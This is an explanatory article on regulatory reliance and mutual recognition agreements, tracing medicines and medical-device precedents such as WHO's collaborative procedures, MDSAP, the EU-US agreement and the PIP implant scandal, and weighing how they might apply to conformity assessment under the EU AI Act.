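# Regulatory reliance and mutual recognition for AI conformity assessment

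## How one regulator uses another's assessment

In regulatory reliance, a regulator in one country bases part of its decision about a product on work that a regulator or testing body elsewhere has already done. Medicines regulators have worked this way for decades, for example through the World Health Organization's certification scheme for medicines in international trade, which has run since 1969. Medical device regulators have since built their own programmes. Policy writers now propose something similar for AI systems, which companies also sell in many countries at once.

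Most of this work is conformity assessment, which means the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets set requirements. Sometimes the regulator's own staff do it. For a new medicine, they read the manufacturer's dossier of laboratory, manufacturing and clinical trial data and inspect the factory. For many devices and industrial goods, the law gives the task to a conformity assessment body, often a private company. The European Union (EU) calls such a body a notified body once it has designated it, and Great Britain calls it an approved body. Many are also accredited, which means an accreditation body has formally found them competent.

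An approval is generally valid only in the country that grants it. Each country's law makes its own regulator accountable for the products sold there, so a manufacturer that wants to sell in thirty countries may have to file thirty applications, and thirty sets of reviewers may read much the same evidence. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* finds that products UN agencies buy for poorer countries typically go through three rounds of review: a first registration, an evaluation by WHO, and registration in the country that will use them. Some of this repetition is useful. A regulator in a hot, humid country needs to know whether a tablet stays stable in that climate, which a reviewer in northern Europe would have had little reason to check.

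### Reliance, recognition, convergence and harmonisation

Definitions usually start from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021; Technical Report Series 1033, Annex 10). It says a regulator practises reliance when it "gives significant weight to assessments performed by another regulatory authority" or trusted institution in reaching its own decision. The regulator that does this is the relying regulator, and the one whose work it uses is the reference regulator. The relying regulator remains "independent, responsible and accountable for the decisions taken", so if a medicine turns out to be harmful, the reference regulator's mistake does not excuse it.

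Recognition goes further than reliance because the regulator accepts the other's decision itself, with little or no review. It usually needs a binding legal provision to do so. Recognition can be one-sided. Mexico, for example, accepts marketing authorisations from certain foreign regulators without requiring them to accept Mexico's. Recognition can also be mutual, in which case governments may write it into a treaty called a mutual recognition agreement.

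Convergence and harmonisation are about requirements. Countries converge when they voluntarily and gradually align their requirements, for instance by adopting the same international standards, but this does not commit them to accepting each other's decisions. They harmonise when they make their technical requirements uniform, as EU members did for the CE mark on devices. Either makes reliance easier, but regulators can rely on each other without either, according to the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group in which device regulators write common guidance. In a hypothetical example from the playbook, a regulator with four risk classes wants to rely on one with three. It maps its classes onto the other's and finds that the other exempts low-risk devices from registration. It therefore relies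 on the other only for moderate- and high-risk devices, because the other does not assess the rest.

### WHO's principles and the conditions behind them

WHO's guidance sets out six principles for reliance. Universality means that reliance suits both rich and poor regulators. Some use it to obtain expertise they lack, and others use it to free their own experts for different work. Sovereignty means that each national regulator chooses whether and how to rely on others and keeps its power to decide. Transparency means that a regulator should disclose whom it relies on and why, and that any regulator that wants to serve as a reference should publish its assessment reports. Reliance must also respect national and regional law, although WHO considers that a regulator may interpret laws that don't mention reliance as permitting it. Consistency means that a regulator defines the products and tasks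 for which it relies on others and then treats similar applications the same way. Competence requires the reference regulator to have a robust system that follows international standards, and the relying regulator to have staff who can judge foreign findings in light of local conditions.

A certificate alone gives a reviewer the conclusion but not the reasoning, so WHO treats access to the complete assessment report as a condition of effective reliance. These reports often contain trade secrets that the manufacturer must agree to release. The reviewer must also be sure that the product is essentially the same as the one the reference regulator examined. WHO also asks for political backing, staff training and upfront funding, and it advises regulators to build trust in stages, from exchanging reports to reviewing applications together.

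A regulator that wants to rely on another also needs evidence that the other is competent. It can assess the other regulator itself or use WHO's benchmarking, which grades national regulatory systems by maturity. In its 2025 annual report, WHO counted 62 member states whose regulators had reached maturity level 3, meaning a stable and well-functioning system, or had a full or transitional place on its list of WHO-Listed Authorities.

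### Three degrees of reliance

IMDRF distinguishes work-sharing, abridged review and recognition, and it gives working examples of each.

In work-sharing, several regulators divide or jointly perform one task. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States do this in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). Together they decide which auditing organisations to admit, and they reassess each one every year. An admitted organisation visits a manufacturer once and checks its quality management system (its procedures for designing, making and monitoring devices) against the requirements of all five countries. One audit report thus replaces what might have been five inspections. Each regulator decides for itself how to use the report, and the device still needs whatever authorisation each country requires, because a manufacturer with good procedures can still make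 a device that does not work. Before opening the programme fully, the regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. In their 2017 report, they concluded that the single audit was viable and identified weaknesses to fix.

Abridged review leaves more to the reference regulator. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) offers it for devices that one of its recognised reference regulators has already approved. The manufacturer submits proof of that approval and a summary of the technical documents, and the intended use in Singapore must be essentially the same as the approved one. HSA then does a shorter assessment of its own, can ask for more information, and makes the final decision. Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, runs a similar "optimised review" and also makes the final decision itself. It requires the foreign approval document to name the device, its manufacturer and its intended use, and it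 accepts only devices essentially identical to the approved version.

IMDRF's main example of recognition is Australia, where the law lists overseas regulators whose decisions the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) may use. Australia chose them for their comparable rules, expertise, cooperation and monitoring of devices after sale. A manufacturer submits its overseas authorisation as evidence when it applies to add a device to the Australian register. The TGA audits some applications, depending on the device's risk class, technology and safety record abroad, and every device must still meet Australian requirements. This is more limited than recognition as WHO defines it, which removes the need for further assessment. The TGA treats the overseas approval as strong evidence but can still examine the basis for it.

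A regulator that relies on another's assessment can also attach conditions. At a workshop in Bangkok in December 2025, officials from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration described cases in which they accepted an overseas certificate but narrowed the device's intended use and required the manufacturer to collect long-term data. The Asia Pacific Medical Technology Association (APACMed), which represents device manufacturers and suppliers, summarises the workshop in *From Concept To Practice* (2026).

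### A medicines scheme, step by step

WHO operates the best-documented scheme for medicines. It begins with prequalification, in which WHO's own assessors evaluate a product and inspect its factory. A manufacturer can then ask national regulators to use those findings, and WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out what follows:

1. The manufacturer signs a consent form for each country, which allows WHO to share its findings with that country's regulator.
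2. It sends the regulator the same dossier that WHO approved, brought up to date, and declares any differences. National fees and filing rules still apply.
3. The regulator agrees to use the procedure for that product.
4. WHO opens its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website to named officials who have signed confidentiality undertakings.
5. The regulator decides within 90 days of gaining access whether to register the product, and tells WHO and the manufacturer within a further 30.

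The national regulator therefore does not repeat the full assessment or the factory inspection, but it still makes its own decision and may refuse the product. When WHO later approves a change to the product, it informs the participating regulators so that the version sold in each country continues to match the one WHO evaluated.

A related procedure covers products that a regulator such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has approved. The relying regulator receives the reference regulator's unredacted reports and has 90 working days to decide. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) counted 65 participating countries.

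### How much time it saves

In that sister procedure, the median time to registration was 111 working days in 2025, and the yearly median has ranged from 76 to 131 since 2021. These figures come from WHO, which runs the procedure, and include the time manufacturers take to answer questions. They have no comparison group. Roldão Santos also reports that Zambia approved the HIV drug lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18. But EMA, WHO and the manufacturer had begun planning in 2024, and the slides give no approval date for the other nine countries in the plan.

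South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications in 2018 and used abridged review to help clear them. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) compared abridged with full review in this project between August 2019 and December 2022. New medicines took a median of 446 days to authorise when both their manufacturing and clinical data had abridged review, against 619 days with full review. Most of the gain came from the manufacturing data, which took a median of 125 days to review instead of 284. Clinical data took 230 days instead of 329.

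Reliance probably explains only part of the gap. Applications were not randomly assigned to the two routes. An application qualified for reliance only if the manufacturer could supply a reference regulator's unredacted report, and reviewers noticed that multinational companies more often supplied complete sets. Such companies may also file better dossiers and answer questions faster. Several of the study's authors worked for SAHPRA. Still, halving the time spent on manufacturing data is a large effect, and the mechanism is clear, since reviewers with less to check ask fewer questions.

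Only 20 to 30% of the applications in the project qualified for abridged review, which also limits the benefit. *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* (Moeti, Litedu and Joubert, 2023) reports that SAHPRA had expected to reduce its backlog by using reliance for most generic medicines, but that this did not happen. SAHPRA did clear the inherited backlog by December 2022, using extra money, extra reviewers and redesigned procedures as well as reliance.

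Results also vary between countries. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* follows one application to approve a new use of a cancer medicine in 19 countries, which all received the same package of foreign reports in late 2024. Fifteen had approved it by May 2025. Oman took a week instead of its standard eight months, but Nigeria took seven months, longer than its standard three. These standard timelines may differ from how long each regulator usually takes.

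### Sovereignty and expertise

Governments worry that they will lose control if they rely on another regulator's assessment, and regulators at the Bangkok workshop named this as the most persistent political barrier. The usual reply is that the national regulator still legally makes the decision, and may ask for more data and impose its own conditions.

South African practice gives that reply some support. Danks and colleagues compared the South African labels of 50 new medicines that had gone through abridged clinical review with the labels the reference regulators had approved. The contraindications differed for 37 of the medicines and the advice on pregnancy and breastfeeding for 42, and the South African text was generally more cautious. Danks and colleagues treat these differences as a failure to embrace reliance, but they are also fairly good evidence that reviewers felt free to disagree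 with the foreign report they were using.

A regulator with very few experts has the legal power to refuse, but may have nobody on staff who could find a reason to. It also depends on documents that others hold. SAHPRA had more than 130 letters from manufacturers permitting it to request reports directly from foreign regulators, but it obtained fewer than five reports that way.

The other objection is that reviewers who work from other people's conclusions will lose the ability to reach their own. HSA told the workshop that its staff had feared this. It therefore started with a narrow scope and had its reviewers work through selected parts of each file, so that they followed the reasoning behind the foreign decision. HSA reduced the depth of review only as experience grew. Thailand's regulator now relies on HSA in turn. In South Africa, reviewers said that new colleagues learned from foreign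 reports how to assess a dossier and word questions to a manufacturer.

This is testimony, and nobody tested reviewers' skills before and after. APACMed goes too far in writing that the success of Singapore and Australia, which both used reliance from the start, confirms that it does not weaken a regulator, because two well-funded agencies cannot show whether it would weaken a poorly funded one. WHO takes the risk seriously and tells regulators to keep scientific staff for the work they cannot borrow, such as monitoring local side effects and overseeing local factories, and to fund reliance in a way that does not damage their finances or competence. HSA's method looks like a sensible precaution, but it takes reviewer time, which offsets some of the saving.

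How a programme measures success affects whether anyone would notice such damage. APACMed criticises "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements signed. It prefers to count review time saved, staff hours moved to riskier products, and safety problems caught earlier, though it reports no results on any of these. Its members profit from faster approval, which helps explain its interest in the first measure, but self-interest is a less likely reason for the other two. The South African study and WHO's figures measure speed. To find out whether reliance lets more faulty products through, a regulator would have to compare recalls and injury reports over several years for products it approved with and without reliance.

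## Mutual recognition agreements under world trade rules

WHO leaves each medicines regulator free to decide whether to rely on others. For traded goods, all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted a mild legal duty to use foreign assessments, under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). The agreement covers mandatory product rules, voluntary standards and the conformity assessment procedures that check products against them. It applies to industrial and agricultural goods but not to services. Members may choose how much protection they want for health, safety and the environment, but they may not make their assessment procedures stricter than necessary to be confident that a product complies. If a manufacturer changes a product after assessment, the new assessment may cover only what is needed to determine whether it still complies.

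### What Article 6 requires

Under Article 6.1 of the agreement, members "shall ensure, whenever possible" that they accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures, even when those procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give as much assurance. The duty is binding but weak, because the importing country judges for itself whether a foreign procedure meets this test. Another government could bring a dispute, but it would find a breach hard to prove.

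Under the same clause, the two governments may need to consult first, and the clause lists two subjects for consultation. The first is whether the foreign body is competent and will remain so (6.1.1). If the body has been shown to follow international guides, for instance through accreditation, the importing country must take this into account as an indication of competence but doesn't have to treat it as proof. The second is whether to accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated (6.1.2).

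Article 6.2 also requires members to write their procedures so that they can accept foreign results "as far as practicable". A law that allowed only domestic laboratories to test a product, with no exceptions, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Article 6.3 only encourages members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) when another member asks. Article 6.4, the last clause, likewise only encourages them to let bodies located abroad take part in their conformity assessment procedures, on terms as good as those for domestic bodies. A country can allow this without a treaty, although it may still insist on one. Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, for example, foreign bodies can act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

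### How an agreement works

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) was the first large MRA, and other governments copied its structure. It works in this order:

1. **Sector annex.** The two sides list the products, the laws that apply to them and the authorities in charge. The 1998 agreement has six annexes, from telecoms equipment to medical devices.
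2. **Designation.** An authority in the exporting country chooses conformity assessment bodies and proposes them to the other side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose each one. If it contests a body's competence with documented evidence, the body stays off the list.
3. **Testing.** A listed body assesses the product in the exporting country, against the importing country's requirements.
4. **Certificate.** The body issues a certificate or report for use in the importing country. Under the device annex, European bodies would send their reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
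5. **Acceptance.** The importing country accepts the result without repeating the work. The device annex says "normally", and if a report has serious gaps the importing side may ask for a new inspection or, in the end, do its own.
6. **Challenge.** Either side can contest a listed body's competence in writing, with reasons, and the body may answer. Joint committees then discuss the case.
7. **Suspension.** If the committees can't agree within short deadlines, the contesting side can have the body suspended. It no longer has to accept new results from that body, but earlier results remain valid unless a regulator decides otherwise, for example on safety grounds.

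Regulators also keep the power to ban or recall a product at once, provided they inform the other side within fifteen days and give reasons. The agreement therefore changes who examines a product before sale, but the importing country's regulator remains responsible for what people can buy there.

### Accepting results and accepting rules

The 1998 agreement expressly does not treat the two sides' rules as equivalent. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) calls this a traditional MRA, the most common kind between governments. An American company that sells in both markets must still meet both sets of rules and may need two assessments. But it can have both assessments done at home, which avoids a second round of testing abroad, some delay, and the risk that a foreign laboratory rejects the product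 over a small difference in test method.

In an enhanced MRA, the governments align their rules first so that one assessment can serve both markets. The EU and the United States have such an agreement for marine equipment, because both base their rules on those of the International Maritime Organization. The EU also offers enhanced MRAs to neighbouring countries that adopt EU product law. Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement requires only that members give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent.

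Australia and New Zealand go further still. A shop in New Zealand may generally sell any product that is legal to sell in Australia, even if it does not meet New Zealand's own standards, and vice versa. The two countries mostly assume that their rules have equivalent aims. But despite their similar institutions and long history of economic integration, they were not willing to accept all of each other's rules for medical products, and in 2010 they made their exemption for therapeutic goods permanent.

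### Many pairs of countries

An MRA normally binds only the countries that sign it. Under the 1998 agreement, the EU does not have to accept a third country's test results just because the United States does. A group of n countries that wants full coverage through bilateral deals therefore needs n(n−1)/2 of them. Ten countries need 45, and an eleventh would have to negotiate ten more. Each deal may contain several annexes, and officials have to keep each annex's lists of laws and bodies up to date.

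Governments can reduce the number of bilateral agreements they need by acting together. The EU negotiates for all its members, and in a 2023 survey the European Commission listed seven MRA partners: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The five regulators in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) jointly admit auditing organisations, which would otherwise require ten bilateral agreements.

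Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass join an arrangement whose members recognise each other's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) each ran one. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation took over the work of both, as the Asia-Pacific accreditation group APAC announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. According to IAF (2026), its single mutual recognition arrangement covers everything the earlier two did. Many documents still use the old names, including guidelines on conformity assessment that the WTO's TBT committee adopted in March 2024. ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment* notes that these guidelines describe how both earlier arrangements can support acceptance of results across borders.

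Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that these arrangements create no obligations for governments. A regulator may accept or refuse a report from an accredited foreign laboratory. Accreditation is evidence of a laboratory's competence at a type of work, but a competent laboratory can still make a mistake about a particular product.

### The EU-US agreement in practice

Some estimates made before the 1998 agreement put its savings at more than $1.5 billion. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only two of its six annexes were working, and that these covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected. The two annexes dealt with telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether electrical products interfere with one another. But the EU had since begun to let manufacturers declare their own telecoms equipment compliant, so they had less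 need of foreign certifiers.

The annex on recreational boats has not operated since 2006. It covered safety, but the EU had added limits on noise and emissions. In electrical safety, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, thought the EU had forwarded applications from laboratories in 15 countries without much review, and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. The EU considered such visits contrary to the spirit of the agreement.

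For medical devices, the US and the EU set aside three years to build confidence through training, exchanges of reports and joint audits. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written jointly with the European Commission, records that in December 2001 neither side was ready to list any conformity assessment bodies. The two sides extended the period by two years. In the following year, the FDA carried out six joint audits with European auditors, and one European body did two inspections alone. The medical device annex was still not working in 2016.

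The medicines annex worked better after it was revised. It covers inspections in which a public inspectorate checks whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice. The original version was "never fully implemented", according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), but a revised one took effect in November 2017. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, because countries have some discretion in how they apply EU law. It began with a small group that included France, Italy and Spain, and completed the list of countries for human medicines in July 2019. Veterinary medicines followed between May 2023 and May 2026.

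The EU and the United States normally no longer repeat each other's inspections, though each may still inspect in the other's territory. Since July 2019, EU importers have been able to stop retesting batches of human medicines made and tested in the United States. From October 2025, EU authorities may decide case by case to use FDA inspections in other countries as well. The arrangement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma.

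The way the revised medicines annex started probably did more to help it succeed where the device annex failed than its subject or the kind of bodies it covered. The device annex could not begin until both sides had listed a substantial number of bodies, so nobody could use the ones that were ready. The revised medicines annex began with the inspectorates that had passed and added the others later. The FDA could also accept part of an authority's work. For example, FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, its list of recognised authorities, excludes sterile veterinary medicines for Bulgaria. The two sides had also run several years of pilot projects together. The medicines annex has a narrower subject than the device annex and asks regulators to trust other public authorities instead of private companies, but both were already true of it in 1998, so they can't be the whole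 explanation.

Governments still use the telecoms annex. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU confirmed that American bodies can become notified bodies under the annex and assess all the essential requirements for radio equipment, including cybersecurity. The two sides also committed to negotiate a separate MRA on cybersecurity.

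### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Political disputes can stop a mutual recognition agreement that works. The EU and Switzerland had recognised each other's medical device assessments for almost two decades when a new EU device regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021. The EU would not update the agreement to cover the new regulation without progress on a wider treaty governing its relations with Switzerland, although the competence of Swiss assessors was not in dispute. The Swiss government ended talks on that treaty the day the regulation began to apply. The EU stopped recognising device certificates from Swiss bodies, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative inside the EU and change their labels. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates because its hospitals needed the products.

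The United Kingdom lost the benefit of the EU's agreements when it left the EU. It had already signed its own MRA with Australia in January 2019, largely copying the EU-Australia text, and the agreement took effect on 1 January 2021. It is a traditional MRA covering medical devices, medicines inspections and other sectors, so a British body assesses products against Australian rules. The two governments could move quickly because they were preserving an arrangement that already worked. Two countries without an existing arrangement should expect an experience closer to that of the EU and the US.

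### Effects on trade

Governments rarely report how much companies use an MRA, so economists look for its effect in trade statistics. *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade?* uses data on 34 countries and 22 manufacturing sectors from 1995 to 2009. Its premise is that an MRA removes only the cost of technical barriers, so it should increase trade most where those barriers had restricted it most. The study finds that the size of the effect can vary greatly with the type of agreement, how long it has been in force, and the industry's technology level and competitiveness.

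This makes an average figure a poor guide to any particular negotiation. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments tend to negotiate MRAs in sectors where trade is already growing and companies are lobbying for them. Some of the gain may come at other countries' expense. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that certain MRAs apply only to goods made in the signatory countries, which can divert trade from producers elsewhere. Trade figures also don't measure whether the products were safe.

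### When the first assessment is wrong

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system from 1997, and under EU law that certificate allowed PIP to sell the implants in every member state. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women in about 65 countries had received PIP implants.

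TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's factory eight times, always with advance notice. It had not examined the implants or the company's purchasing records, which could have revealed how little approved gel PIP was buying. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that the law then in force placed no general duty on a notified body to examine devices, check a manufacturer's records or make unannounced visits. A notified body had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not comply.

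The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and then replaced its medical device law with Regulation 2017/745, which also left the Swiss agreement out of date. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help assess a body before its own country designates it. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples taken there.

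These changes make the first assessment more reliable, but its mistakes still affect every country that accepts it. Suppose two bodies each have a one in ten chance of missing a certain fault, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each assesses the product for its own country, the fault reaches both markets one time in a hundred. If the second country instead accepts the first body's certificate, the fault reaches both markets one time in ten. In reality the difference is smaller, because a company that deceives one auditor can often deceive another in the same way. But a second assessment sometimes helps. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. That inspection concerned saline implants, so it does not prove that the FDA would have found the industrial silicone.

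An MRA's suspension procedure helps only after someone notices that an assessment body is doing poor work. The 1998 device annex therefore also provided for an alert system through which each side would tell the other about confirmed problems and recalls. Such a system needs hospitals and surgeons to report injuries and regulators to follow up, including in countries that leave pre-sale assessment to others.

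## Applying mutual recognition to AI systems in general

The EU AI Act already provides for mutual recognition. Under Article 39, a conformity assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance" (European Commission, *Article 39*). The article has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*).

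*Recital 127* of the Act asks the European Commission to explore international instruments for recognition and "in particular pursue" MRAs, citing the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. A recital helps courts interpret a law, but it creates no duty that another country could enforce.

No EU agreement appears to cover AI Act assessments yet. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) applies only to the sectors and laws in its annexes, so one that predates the Act does not extend to it automatically. The EU's agreement with Japan, in force since 2002, covers telecoms and radio equipment, electrical products, laboratory practice for chemicals and manufacturing practice for medicines. On 2 March 2026, the EU and Switzerland signed an update to their MRA, which will take effect with a wider package of treaties. According to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), it contains rules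 for twenty product sectors. Software that ranks job applicants has no obvious place in an agreement organised by product sector.

### The delayed timetable

In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements that assessors would check. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

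The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed to comply, were late. EU countries were also late in setting up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. The European Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies when it proposed the change in November 2025.

The new law is meant to speed up designation. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, can submit a single application under both laws if the device law allows it. The new law also adds a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a body may assess. Still, a foreign government that opened talks now would be asking the EU to accept its assessors while EU countries were still designating their own.

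### A Japanese face recognition system

Suppose a Japanese company makes a remote biometric identification system, which compares faces in camera footage with a database to identify people at a distance. The company wants to sell the system to a private airport operator in the EU in 2028, for a use that EU privacy law permits, and it wants a body in Japan to certify the system.

The company must first find out whether it needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that a company may choose between assessing itself and using a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. If neither exists, or if the company has followed only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. Late standards therefore increase the demand for outside assessment. Once the EU publishes complete standards, the company could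 follow them and assess itself, so an MRA that took several years to negotiate might take effect after much of the need for it had gone.

If the company meant the system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority would have to act as the notified body, so a private body in Japan or Europe could not do the assessment. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for assessing systems built on the same company's general-purpose AI model, and it delegates these assessments to notified bodies. An agreement with Japan would need to specify whether the AI Office could delegate to a Japanese body.

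For the airport system, the EU and Japan would need a new annex that names the AI Act and the authorities in charge. A Japanese authority would then propose a body, and the EU would check whether the body is competent and independent of the companies it assesses. The body's scope would have to include the EU code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for AI that processes images and video. The EU would presumably add the body to NANDO, its public database of notified bodies. NANDO already includes recognised Swiss bodies, according to *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economic affairs ministry.

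The Japanese body would assess the company's quality management system and technical documentation against EU requirements, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If there were still no harmonised standards, the body would have to decide for itself how accurate the system needed to be, and a German body might decide differently. The certificate would be valid in the EU but would not affect what the company may sell in Japan.

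If the company lawfully sells one unit of a given type and model in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling that model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design.

Reciprocity is another obstacle. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI development and does not require companies to certify AI systems. An agreement limited to AI would therefore save European exporters very little, and Japan would probably have to offer the EU something in another sector.

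### Self-assessment elsewhere in Annex III

Biometrics is one of eight areas in Annex III. The other seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In these seven areas, Article 43 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) to assess their own systems without a notified body.

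A Canadian company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would check its own quality management system and documentation and then declare that the product complies. It can already do this in Toronto, and an MRA would not help because there is no European certifier for a Canadian one to replace. The telecoms annex of the EU-US agreement lost much of its use in the same way.

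The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Foreign bodies could supply some of that capacity, which is the best practical argument for negotiating agreements early.

Third-party assessment is more common for AI inside regulated products, where the product's own law sets the procedure. Some MRAs already list foreign bodies for such products, but their annexes name the older product laws, so governments would probably have to add the AI Act before those bodies could certify the AI. Similarly, EU bodies designated under the product laws may assess AI for now if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

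### Proposals for wider recognition

Several proposals would go beyond Article 39, and they differ in what a regulator would accept. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montreal AI centre CEIMIA, proposes "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", for example by having several countries write the same standard into law. Rules would converge first, and recognition would come later. The report's plan for standards organisations makes certification and assurance the "unifying layer", which suggests that regulators would eventually accept a certificate or audit based on shared standards. Its plan for governments puts verification systems in the third and fourth years and cross-border integration from the fourth year to the end of the fifth. Building verification first is sensible, given that the EU and the United States signed their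 device annex before they trusted each other's assessors. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and large developers would gain from fewer separate assessments.

Kulothungan and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*, want regulators to accept the certificate itself. Under the MRAs they propose, an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met shared baseline requirements for safety and ethics. Governments would agree on common criteria for risk assessment and recognise each other's data protection rules. Their example of this enhanced MRA is the United States or Asian countries recognising a model approved under the EU AI Act. They don't explain what the United States would offer in return. Faveri and colleagues found in 2025 that no US federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models. Most high-risk systems in Annex III will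 also have no outside certificate, so an American regulator would often have to accept a company's own declaration of compliance with European law.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, already works across borders. It covers an AI management system: how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and monitors the AI it builds or uses. Accreditation arrangements between countries can give a foreign regulator some confidence in the auditor. But the audit is of the organisation, so the certificate does not show that any particular AI system is accurate or safe. Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system while it sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The certificate also does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal do that. It is probably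 most useful in abridged review, where a regulator could skip questions about general procedures and spend its time on the product.

Some governments have published tables, often called crosswalks, that map one country's AI framework onto another's. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority matched NIST's voluntary risk management framework with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. Such a table helps a company reuse its documents, but neither government agrees to accept anything. Two frameworks may both include a fairness test but use different data, measures and pass marks. Like IMDRF's mapping of device risk classes, a crosswalk can only be a preliminary step towards reliance.

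*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries accept each other's legal regimes. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. Countries could enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The proposal resembles the WHO's benchmarking of medicines regulators, but adds a trade penalty.

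One advantage of certifying jurisdictions is that a competent national regulator can monitor an AI model as it changes, while a certificate for the model describes it only at one time. Penalizing uncertified jurisdictions would be difficult, because customs officers can't tell which model helped to design a car part, and a ban would punish careful companies for their government's failures. A government might also pass good laws to obtain certification and then fail to enforce them, so inspectors would have to examine actual cases as well as legislation.

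### Requirements that express different values

Many AI requirements protect rights as well as physical safety, and countries disagree about those rights. The EU largely forbids police to use real-time face recognition in public places, while some other governments use it widely. China requires generative AI services to control political content. A country may therefore learn little from a certificate that a system meets another country's idea of acceptable use.

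A traditional MRA avoids much of this problem because the foreign body applies the importing country's rules. The Japanese body in the example would not have to share European views about privacy to apply European rules. This works well for things a laboratory can measure, such as whether a system misidentifies women more often than men. It works less well when the assessor must judge whether human oversight is adequate or a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. For those questions, a regulator could use abridged review, accepting the foreign measurements but making the judgment itself. The objection applies more strongly to Kulothungan and Gupta's proposal because countries would accept approvals issued under each other's rules.

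### Immature tests and joint testing

A foreign test result is useful if a domestic laboratory would probably have reached the same one. Nobody can yet guarantee this for much of AI, because a language model's score can change with the wording of the questions, the number of attempts, the tools it is allowed to use and how the tester grades its answers. Accreditation does not solve this, because two competent laboratories can correctly follow different methods and get different results.

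Regulators could begin with properties that people already know how to measure. The accuracy of face recognition is a good candidate. NIST has tested algorithms from developers in many countries for more than two decades, using the same images and measures for each, and buyers outside the United States use the results. These tests measure accuracy, but not how an airport trains its staff or handles a false match. An MRA could still start with accuracy testing and add other subjects as methods improve, as the revised EU-US medicines annex added inspectorates once they had passed assessment.

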